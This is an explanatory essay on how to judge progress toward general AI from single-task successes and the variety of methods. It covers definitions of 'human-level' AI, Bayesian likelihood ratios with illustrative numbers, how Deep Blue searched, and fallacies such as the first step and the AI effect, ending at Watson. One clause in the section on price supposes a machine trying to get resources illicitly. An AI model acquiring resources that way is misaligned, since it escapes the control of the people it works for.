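# Judging progress toward general AI from the variety of methods and from narrow milestones

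## Narrow AI, general AI and what counts as evidence of progress

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that could do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person can. The goal of building one is nearly as old as the field. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and his colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, a program they hoped would handle many kinds of problems, but the project failed. Much of the AI research since then has produced programs that each do a single task, such as playing chess, planning routes or recognising faces.

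Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far off general AI is, so people have relied on indirect signs. One is machines' success at single tasks, especially board games. Another is the variety of techniques available to researchers. How strongly either sign indicates progress depends on what "narrow AI" and "general AI" mean, which is less settled than one would expect, and on what makes an observation support a hypothesis.

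### The basic terms

Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of related tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general AI as a system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Cognitive tasks here involve processing information, solving problems and making decisions, as opposed to physical work. Other definitions also require the ability to learn. A machine with a thousand built-in skills that could never learn another might meet the glossary's definition but not these. Formal definitions of generality differ in much the same way.

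Today's large language models, which write code, translate and answer questions about law, fit neither term well. The safety report calls them "general-purpose AI", meaning only that they do a variety of tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) classifies ChatGPT, like Siri, as narrow AI and claims that most experts agree. That is hard to reconcile with its own definition of narrow AI as a system with a single function. "Narrow" has started to mean "not yet general", which is much vaguer than "having a single function".

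A method is a way of building AI systems. Tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. A neural network adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs fit its training examples. Logic programming derives conclusions from facts and rules written by a programmer. One method can yield hundreds of narrow systems, and one system can combine several methods, so the number of methods in use does not determine the number of things machines can do.

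A milestone is a publicly recognised first success at a task, such as IBM's computer Deep Blue defeating the world chess champion. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers predicted when milestones would be "achieved and made public". A 2016 survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible for years without anyone attempting it, so a change in forecasts between the two surveys may reflect only the change of question.

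A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a research community adopts them as its shared standard. Benchmarking spread from speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. An organiser published training data, competitors built systems from it, and a referee scored how well those systems did a specific practical job.

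Raji and colleagues object to how developers and users later came to treat ImageNet (a very large collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a set of English-language tests) as measures of general visual or linguistic ability. Teams had assembled the tasks largely from what was easy to get, not from a theory of that ability. A high score may therefore not mean what the test's name suggests. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, reports that few benchmarks, if any, have had their construct validity established. Checking a new benchmark against an old one therefore does little to show that the new one is valid, because the old one may be invalid too.

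### What "human-level" leaves open

Most definitions of general AI compare it with people, usually through the phrase "human-level". Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, examined the phrase in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), notes she wrote that September for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She doubted that the term could be made clear, so she tried to explain how it is unclear instead of settling on a meaning.

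The first item on her list is price. A machine that does whatever a person does, regardless of cost, is very different from one that does it for a person's wage. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the example of a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such a system would replace almost nobody at work, but it would matter a good deal for how people react to the technology and for whether a machine might try to get resources illicitly. For wages and economic growth, the relevant machine is the one at human cost. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought the expensive machine could plausibly come years before the affordable one, and noticed that people often imagine both arriving together because they have no separate words for them. The distinction can decide a forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by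 2043 is <1% likely*, require AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they state that even an unambiguous superhuman AGI would not qualify if it were expensive.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ on which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. The tasks could be anything people can be paid for or only mental tasks, and it is unclear whether daydreaming counts. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. If this doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace everyone without ever reaching human level, but counting it makes buyers' preference the standard, which many ordinary machines already meet. Grace similarly points out that almost everyone once worked in farming, so farm machinery long ago passed the test of replacing most workers. Requiring AI to match people at every job is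 too strict, because a few diners who insist on a human waiter would be enough to keep AI from meeting that standard.

Readers of a forum thread, *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, variously took the phrase to mean the level of the median person, the mean person, or anyone from the 10th percentile of human ability upwards. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the comparison with humans has no fixed reference point, because people differ in upbringing, schooling, culture and available tools. It also argues that human competence is an adaptation to a rather narrow range of problems, so matching it would not prove generality in any formal sense. That second point seems mathematically right, but it matters less to the everyday idea, since someone who asks for a machine as versatile as a person is not asking for one that can solve every conceivable problem. People are specialised too, however.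 *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, gives the example of somebody who is good at chess and weaker at tennis. No human has ever met the standard set by one of the several definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which requires a machine to match the best professional in virtually every field.

Grace points out that if "human-level" AI must at least equal people in every skill, the first such machine will exceed them in most. Machines' abilities have always improved at different rates. If that continues, a machine will match people in everything only when its slowest skill catches up, and by then the quicker ones will have been past human level for some time, perhaps far past it. For example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than humans at arithmetic from its first day. This makes "human-level"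 a misleading name. Grace considered a looser standard, under which a machine need only be competitive with a person overall, even if it is worse at some skills, but she set it aside because it is hard to define in a meaningful way. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman.

If general AI arrives only when machines master the last skill it requires, its timing depends on the skill that takes longest to master. News that a machine has mastered another skill is usually about one that takes less time, so it is limited evidence of how close general AI is.

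Small changes in wording can shift expert forecasts of general AI by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites expert surveys whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047. The experts do not reach even odds on the full automation of labour until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can seemingly do every job made up of those tasks. Public claims to have reached AGI are similarly loose about what the term means. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI". According to Gulf News's *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money*, he was answering an interviewer who had defined AGI as a system able to start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars, and he added that the company need not last. In September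 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) remarks that neither September statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Two inferences about progress

With the terms in place, it is possible to write out what people infer from the two signs. The inference from a single task runs roughly like this:

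1. People do task X by using their general intelligence.
2. A machine now does task X.
3. So general AI is nearer.

The conclusion needs a further premise: that whatever lets the machine do X is also part of what a machine would need to do everything else. People often rely on this premise but rarely state it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) observes that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people often assume the whole field is that much further along. She cites descriptions of Deep Blue and later IBM's question-answering system Watson as "first steps", and of the language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence".

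The inference from the variety of methods is less familiar:

1. Nobody knows which method, or which combination of methods, would produce general AI.
2. Researchers now have more methods, and more kinds of method, than they used to.
3. The more methods they have, the better the chance that the right one is among them.
4. So general AI is nearer.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which treats methods a little like lottery tickets. It also matters whether methods accumulate. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's history, older techniques of symbol manipulation gave way by around the 1990s to neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by variation and selection), which were less brittle and better at learning from experience. This was progress of a kind, but a field that replaces one method with another may end up with no more methods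 than it had before.

The claim worth debating in both arguments is that the new fact should make us expect general AI sooner than we did before, or make us more confident that present research leads to it. The word "nearer" doesn't capture this, because if general AI is going to arrive at all, every passing day brings it nearer, with or without a chess victory.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

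How much a fact should change a belief depends on a comparison. Take the hypothesis that research is on a path to general AI, and take as the observation some success, say a machine winning at a hard game. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the success if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief, most simply in odds:

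*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose somebody starts with a 20% belief that research is on such a path. Suppose also that the machine is 90% likely to win if research is on the path and 80% likely to win if it isn't, because clever engineering for that one game would probably be enough. In 100 possible worlds, research is on the path in 20, and the machine wins in 18 of those. It also wins in 64 of the other 80. Research is therefore on the path in 18 of the 82 worlds where the machine wins, so belief rises from 20% to about 22%. Although the win was impressive and very likely if research was on the path, it is almost no evidence for the path because it was nearly as likely otherwise.

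If the success is only 10% likely off the path, it happens in 8 of those 80 worlds instead of 64. Of the 26 worlds where it happens, 18 are then on the path, so the probability of being on the path rises to about 69%.

| Chance of success on the path | Chance off the path | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
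| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The last column shows that, in the first case, a failure would be more informative than a success. It would lower belief by nine points, whereas the success raised it by two. A success is expected under either hypothesis, so a failure would be more surprising.

The comparison is necessary because the hypothesis that best explains an event can still be improbable. Grace's notes contain a good example, though she uses it to explain a point of statistics. You receive a message saying you have won a car. Such a message is most probable if you have won one, since the organisers would almost certainly tell you, whereas any particular spam email is unlikely to mention a car. But there is so much more spam than there are car prizes that you have most likely won nothing. Similarly, a game victory may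 be most expected under the hypothesis of a path to general AI, as it is in both rows of the table, but that hypothesis may still be improbable after the victory.

A run of successes is also hard to weigh because the successes are seldom independent. If they were, ten successes with the weak ratio of 1.125 would raise a 20% belief to about 45%. But once a technique has beaten the champion at one board game, a win at a similar game is likely whether or not general AI is in prospect, so the ratio for that win is close to 1. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), a small attempt to apply Bayes' rule to AI milestones, allows for this by counting a whole class of game victories as the single case of Deep Blue, on the ground that more evidence of one kind brings diminishing returns. The principle is sound, but deciding what counts as one kind is a matter of judgement, and the same work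 enters the later game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as separate evidence.

One safeguard is to decide in advance which observations would count as evidence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers said what would considerably change their minds about machines taking over AI research. Some pointed to the length of task an AI system can complete, with 40 hours of work as one marker. One wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, and several would wait until companies no longer needed researchers. That last sign would have an enormous likelihood ratio, but only because it is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to predict. An earlier sign gives more warning, but its value as evidence depends on how likely it would be to appear even if that outcome were not coming. This probability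 is the hardest to estimate because, before a machine has done a task, nobody knows how many ways there are to do it.

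## Chess and the belief that it needed general intelligence

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. It could only play chess, though for decades some of the best-known people in AI had expected a machine that strong to be much more than a chess player. Deep Blue's builders later published how it worked, so we can say fairly exactly where that expectation went wrong.

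### The argument in its different strengths

The idea that chess takes a mind is older than computers. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) starts with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770 and that toured Europe for decades with a human player hidden inside. People regarded chess as the summit of human intellect and took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum connects the AI pioneers' interest in games with a Western philosophical tradition in which reason separates people from animals, which made logic look like the basis of intelligence.

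In full, the argument goes like this:

1. People have to think to play chess well.
2. The thinking they do is general. They plan, judge and learn from experience, as they do elsewhere in life.
3. So a machine that plays as well as the champion must be able to think in this general way.

The best-known texts differ in how far they endorse the belief that chess needs general intelligence. The mathematician Claude Shannon claimed the least. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), an article for general readers, he called the problem "of no importance in itself" and used it to illustrate what computers might do besides arithmetic. Elsewhere that year, in a passage Ensmenger quotes, he observed that people generally consider chess to require thinking. A successful program would therefore force them either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon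 left both options open. Many people have since chosen the second, a habit now known as the AI effect.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in their 1958 paper on chess programs. They wrote that chess was the intellectual game par excellence, and that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". People usually quote this sentence without its condition. Ensmenger explains that the three wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. This condition makes the argument much stronger, because a machine that plays well by the same process as a person presumably has whatever is general in that process. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays well by some other process.

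Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the printed version of an address that Simon gave to American operations researchers on 14 November 1957. It predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level. AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, counts the chess forecast as one of four ten-year predictions in the address. Another, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The address also made a much broader claim, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people had ever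 applied their minds to. Simon listed chess and psychology as separate predictions, so he did not openly infer general AI from a chess champion, but he presented the chess forecast and the broader claim in the same lecture as parts of one advance.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, gave the boldest version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He speculated that there might be, but that they would be general intelligences with moods of their own, and that one might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. His answer states the third step outright. It also rules out a champion program that can only play chess, so it could turn out to be false.

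John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, is associated with the comparison between chess and the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, though he credited it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), McCarthy recalled that Kronrod may have used it around 1966 to placate physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match against Stanford. Geneticists learn much faster from fruit flies than from more useful animals, such as elephants, because a generation of flies takes two weeks to breed and a bottle holds thousands of them. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) lists two similar advantages of chess for AI research. Researchers can compare a program with people at every level of ability, and chess positions pose a variety of problems that call for a variety of mental mechanisms. McCarthy expected people who worked on chess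 to discover mechanisms that AI would need elsewhere, but he did not predict that a champion machine would be generally intelligent. A match result therefore cannot settle whether he was right, because that depends on what they discovered.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue's basic procedure goes back to Shannon. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole position, so a machine could in principle find the best move by listing every possible line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But there are far too many lines to list. Ensmenger takes an average of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, counting both players' turns, which gives more than 10^130. A program therefore looks only some turns ahead and uses a formula, called the evaluation function, to estimate how good the resulting positions are. A crude evaluation function adds up the pieces,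 counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

A rule called minimax uses these estimates to choose a move. Suppose that positive scores favour White and that it is White's turn. Black will answer each move with the reply that leads to the lowest score, so White gives each move that score and picks the move with the highest.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. For example, if White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, there are nine final positions. The program evaluates them row by row, from left to right.

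| White's move | Score after first reply | After second reply | After third reply | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | skipped | skipped | at most −2 |
| C | +4 | 0 | skipped | at most 0 |

Black's best reply to A leaves White with a score of +1. Black's first reply to B leaves White with −2. The program then drops B without checking the other two replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were even worse for White. The first reply to C leaves White with a very good score, but the second leaves 0, which is less than +1, so the program drops C too. It plays A after evaluating six positions instead of nine, and the three skipped scores could not have changed that choice.

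The number of evaluations depends on their order. If the program had started C with the reply that scores 0, it would have needed only five. In general, with *b* moves at each turn and a search of *d* turns (*d* being even), plain minimax evaluates *b^d* positions, while alpha-beta pruning with the best possible ordering evaluates 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. In the example, those numbers are nine and five. With chess's 38 moves and six turns, they are about 3 billion and about 110,000. Real programs cannot order moves perfectly, since they would have to know the best move already, but good guesses achieve much of this reduction.

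Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, described in their paper *Deep Blue* (2002) what they added to this scheme. At the start of a game, the machine played from an opening book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had prepared by hand. After that it searched. One of its 30 general-purpose processors explored the first few turns and passed the resulting positions to the others. These explored a few more turns and passed their positions to 480 chips built only for chess, which finished the search and scored the final positions. The chips' evaluation function covered about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns, and the team set most of the weights by hand. A three-minute search went about twelve turns deep along every line, and much deeper where one side's moves forced the other's. For endings, the machine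 had databases giving the outcome of every position with five or fewer pieces and of some with six.

According to a fact sheet for the match reported by Tech Monitor, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. The builders measured an average of 126 million a second over the longer searches of the match. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine in the class of Belle, a champion chess machine of the early 1980s, ran perhaps a thousand times faster.

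Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the last game, Kasparov fell into a trap and resigned after 19 moves, just over an hour into play, according to Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and IBM dismantled it before anyone could gather more. Whether it was stronger than Kasparov soon stopped mattering, because later programs surpassed every human player.

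### The step that failed

An endgame that McCarthy discussed eight years before the match best shows where the argument fails. Hans Berliner had used the position in his 1974 dissertation to argue that a chess program needs a global strategy. White has to walk the king around a locked group of pawns and capture one of Black's. Berliner thought a program searching five turns ahead would miss the plan and move its king towards the centre. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer chess championship to try the position. All their programs solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds, with the help of tables of positions they had already examined.

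McCarthy explained that a person solves it differently, by forming the goal of going around the pawns. White has another pawn that threatens to become a queen, so the black king must stay on one of the eight squares from which it can stop that pawn. As long as it does, the player can ignore which of the eight it is on, and so doesn't have to calculate most of Black's individual moves. The win takes at most ten moves, but a person would find the problem no harder if White's king started further away and the win took 14. Setting a goal and seeing which of the opponent's actions are irrelevant to it are abilities with obvious uses outside chess, but the programs found the same win without either.

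The first step of the argument therefore stands, since a person who can examine only two positions a second has to plan and judge to play well. The second step is roughly right too, although Ensmenger cites research in which human players rarely looked more than a move or two ahead and relied largely on recognising patterns, some of which are surely useless away from the board. The third step fails because it assumes that if people can do a task only by general thinking, a machine must do it that way too. A machine that could examine positions 60 million times faster than Kasparov did not need to think as he did to play well.

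Chess also suits that kind of machine. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, a review he wrote for the journal *Science* the month after the match, points out that a chess position has only about 40 legal moves. He imagines "wide chess", played on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, because they split a position into parts, analyse each part somewhat separately and then consider how the parts interact. A program built on the principles of 1997 would face so many moves at each turn that it could not search deeply. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that Deep Blue's ability depended closely on the size of the board, and so was not general even among chess-like games.

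Deep Blue's play did depend on general intelligence in one sense, because people used theirs to decide which features of a position mattered, how to weight them, and which openings to play. They had learned this as people ordinarily learn things, and they wrote down the part that applied to chess. Deep Blue could not have done the same work for another game.

The mistake about chess was part of a wider pattern in which people judged how hard tasks would be for AI by how hard they are for humans. *Superintelligence Reading Group* summarises Bostrom's view that tasks people thought intellectually demanding, such as board games, turned out to be easy for AI, while seemingly easy ones, such as identifying objects, turned out to be hard.

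Informed observers could have worked much of this out before 1997, and some did. In 1989 McCarthy thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would produce a program able to beat the champion within ten years, probably with special chess hardware. Deep Blue did so in eight years, using such hardware. In 1957 it was reasonable to believe that no machine would become champion without some deep discovery about thought, so the likelihood ratio of a victory, as evidence of progress towards general AI, would have been high. By 1989 programs had been getting closer to the champion's level for decades simply because computers became faster, so the ratio had fallen close to 1 before the match.

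### How people read the result

Popular coverage treated the match as a contest between humanity and machines. *Newsweek*'s cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand", and the jacket of a later book by Monty Newborn, who had helped arrange the matches, compared the victory with the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. People who knew how the machine worked were less impressed, but they disagreed about why.

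Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, after an earlier match in which Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov but lost overall. "My God, I used to think chess required thought", he told a reporter, in a remark Ensmenger quotes. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". It would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts, because he had put his expectation in print 17 years earlier. When it failed, he gave up the premise that was at fault instead of insisting that Deep Blue must be a general intelligence.

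The computer scientist Drew McDermott drew the opposite conclusion from flight in a *New York Times* article in May 1997. He argued that Deep Blue really does think about chess, just as an aeroplane really does fly although it doesn't flap its wings. His better argument was that grandmasters' impression that they consider only a few positions doesn't settle how much processing goes on, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do. McCarthy had not been persuaded by a similar defence of brute force in 1989. He allowed that massive parallel processing might help a player to notice the plan of going around the pawns, but said that a much simpler line of thought was enough to show that the plan works.

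McDermott seems right that "it only searches" is a poor reason for denying that something thinks, since any process looks unintelligent when described in small enough steps. But he also granted that Deep Blue was only a little bit intelligent and that its knowledge covered an extremely narrow area, so he and Hofstadter agreed that it lacked generality. The old argument that chess needs general intelligence therefore fails even if Deep Blue was thinking, because it could think about chess at the highest level without being able to think about anything else.

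During the match, Kasparov suspected that people were intervening, because some of Deep Blue's play seemed too human to him. His later essay, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018), is much calmer. He writes that people and machines could compete at chess for only a short period, which ended for good soon after his defeat. A smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. But Kasparov argues that chess is still useful as a laboratory for studying cognition, and he cites AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself the game. He ends by recommending that people and machines work together, which was sensible advice for chess itself. McCarthy had correctly predicted in 1989 that people would stay interested in human chess, as they had in foot races after the invention of the bicycle, and that players would use programs to train and to analyse positions.

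### Racing fruit flies

In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed over the preceding decades as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

He named three human techniques that programs would need for problems harder than chess. The first is forward pruning, which means ignoring unpromising moves without examining them. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, it relies on judgement and can discard the best move. The second is reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, whereas the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. The third is splitting a position into parts, as in wide chess. Early programs used forward pruning and analogy, but programmers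 abandoned both in favour of more computation.

This was the right decision for anyone who wanted to win. McCarthy admits that programs improved when they dropped forward pruning, around 1969, because early versions of it sometimes discarded good moves. But he objected that tournaments rewarded better hardware instead of better ideas, and he proposed that organisers admit only programs with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a single design of machine. He had also suggested, in 1989, contests in which programs had to answer questions about critical positions after examining as few positions as possible. He believed that search could be made thousands or even millions of times more efficient. AlphaZero later partly supported this, since it examines far fewer positions than conventional programs do, though it uses much more computation on each one.

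Ensmenger explains how brute-force search came to dominate computer chess. Shannon had distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth from programs that follow only the promising lines, as people do. He preferred selective search but described only exhaustive search in detail. Exhaustive search was hard to break and simple to program. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Exhaustive programs also improved with faster computers, without any new ideas. After one of them won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search.

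Chess also had social advantages. Players already had a notation that computers could read, a numerical rating system and a calendar of tournaments, so programmers could demonstrate progress every year. Few other areas of AI could do this, and the demonstrations were useful against critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play a program called MacHack, and he lost. A newsletter for AI researchers announced the result with delight. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and as Ensmenger notes, the defeat was irrelevant to his larger criticism of AI. The researchers were treating a win at chess as evidence about everything else, an especially weak case of inferring general ability from a single task.

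Ensmenger concludes that the focus on chess distracted researchers from more general and theoretically fruitful work, and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. The second claim is well supported. McCarthy, who worked in the field, says much the same, and even Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, who both wrote chess programs, thought it unfortunate that computer chess had such a powerful idea so early. The exceptions had little to do with tournaments. In 1968 Barbara Huberman (later Barbara Liskov) wrote a program for a few simple endgames. It judged whether one position was better or worse than another, as chess books do, instead of giving each a score. McCarthy thought that AI in general would need comparisons of this kind.

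The claim that chess diverted AI as a whole is harder to accept fully. It depends on what the same people would have achieved otherwise, which nobody knows. McCarthy's account of research funding also casts doubt on it. A manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, once agreed that a student's chess thesis was worthwhile but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. If the people who funded AI research found chess embarrassing, it probably didn't take much funding from other work. It may still have taken talent and attention, and it certainly shaped what the public expected a breakthrough to look like.

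When Ensmenger wrote in 2011, some researchers hoped that Go would be a better model problem for AI research than chess. The best Go programs were then no stronger than advanced amateurs, because a Go position can have up to 361 possible moves, too many for exhaustive search. McCarthy had concluded from this difficulty in 1997 that Go programs would have to divide the board into parts, and he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a computer do that well.

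## What success at a single task can show

Deep Blue's victory was weak evidence of progress towards general AI, but other successes at a single task may be stronger evidence. Researchers have a few ideas for judging how much such a success shows, and most are warnings against reading too much into it. Two later successes, IBM's at a television quiz and several companies' in mathematics, are good tests of these warnings because they turned out so differently.

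### First steps

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for a habit he saw among optimistic AI researchers, and Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. In Dreyfus's definition, which Mitchell quotes, the fallacy is to assume that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards genuine AI from the start, so that even a tiny improvement to a program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this with claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

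A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the moon, but it can't climb past the top of the tree, and we can't infer that limit from its height above the ground. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than a monkey can climb, yet rockets eventually reached the moon. So a small success can be a first step, but to judge whether it is, we need to know something about how the technique would continue, which we can't learn from the size of the success.

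Mitchell's version, the first of the four fallacies in her paper, is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises her talk on the subject, describes the mistake as thinking that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in all of them. Her evidence is mostly historical. The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules written by human specialists, but they failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Deep neural networks, which replaced them, often learn shortcuts, which are statistical regularities that give correct answers on the training examples for the wrong reasons.

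This history supports the claim that success in one area needn't lead to progress elsewhere. It doesn't show that there is no continuum between narrow and general AI, and Mitchell doesn't quite say that it does. She says it is debated whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental is missing. Her argument is best read as shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who calls a result a step towards general AI should explain why the technique would keep producing progress towards it.

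### Hard tasks and "AI-complete" tasks

Perhaps some tasks are so demanding that success at one of them would be enough evidence of progress toward general AI. People tend to pick tasks that they find difficult themselves, but this is a poor guide to what is difficult for a computer. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that perception and movement rest on about a billion years of evolution and work so well that we don't notice them, whereas deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin addition.

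Experienced researchers have overlooked this. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. As late as 2016, Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, said that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Google DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is far harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

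Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to measure a machine's progress by how hard its tasks are for people, but it is less useful for predicting which tasks will be easy for machines. Machines have since become good at recognising faces and transcribing speech, which people do without effort. Mitchell also lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and few people would have predicted that. The paradox seems to be partly a pattern that people notice afterwards, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, don't seem paradoxical.

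Researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if they think only a general AI could do it. Candidates have included understanding natural language, computer vision and coping with unexpected circumstances. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, a large family of problems for which an efficient method for any one would yield an efficient method for all the rest.

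If a task were AI-complete, a machine without general intelligence could not do it, so success would show that the machine had general intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", but computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate other problems into it. Nobody has a comparable proof for vision or language. Calling these tasks AI-complete therefore only restates the belief that they need general intelligence, without supporting it. People once believed the same about chess.

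The label "AI-complete" also tends to fit a much broader task than the one a machine eventually does. Translating any text as well as the best human expert might require knowing nearly everything that people know, but translating most news articles well enough for readers to follow them doesn't. A milestone needs a definite test, and defining one usually removes much of what made the task seem AI-complete.

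### Moving the goalposts

The opposite complaint is that sceptics never give machines any credit. The historian Pamela McCorduck and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both noticed that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence and call it mere computation, a habit known as the AI effect. The habit is real, but a particular change of mind can still be fair, as Douglas Hofstadter's was about chess.

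Some arithmetic helps separate the fair cases from the unfair ones. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that research is on a path to general AI, and imagine 100 possible worlds. This time a machine may succeed at a task either with a technique that would work on many other tasks or with one built only for this task.

| What happens | Worlds on the path (of 20) | Worlds off the path (of 80) | Belief afterwards |
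|---|---|---|---|
| Success by a broad technique | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Success by a special-purpose technique | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Failure | 2 | 40 | 5% |

Someone who hears only that the machine succeeded should raise their belief to 31%, since 18 of the 58 worlds with a success are on the path. If they then learn that the technique was special-purpose, they should go back down to 20%. They are responding to new information, though to an observer it looks like moving the goalposts because the same achievement no longer impresses them.

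The table also shows what unfair revision looks like. A person whose belief would drop to 5% after a failure can't consistently stay at 20% after every kind of success. Some discovery about how the machine succeeded must be able to raise their belief, and it is reasonable to ask a sceptic, preferably before the result, which discovery that would be. If they answer that any technique will seem like mere computation once they understand it, they are refusing to treat the task as evidence, and they shouldn't have cited machines' failures at it either.

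### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful human players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The show's clues are full of puns and allusions, so winning at it looked much more like general understanding than winning at chess did.

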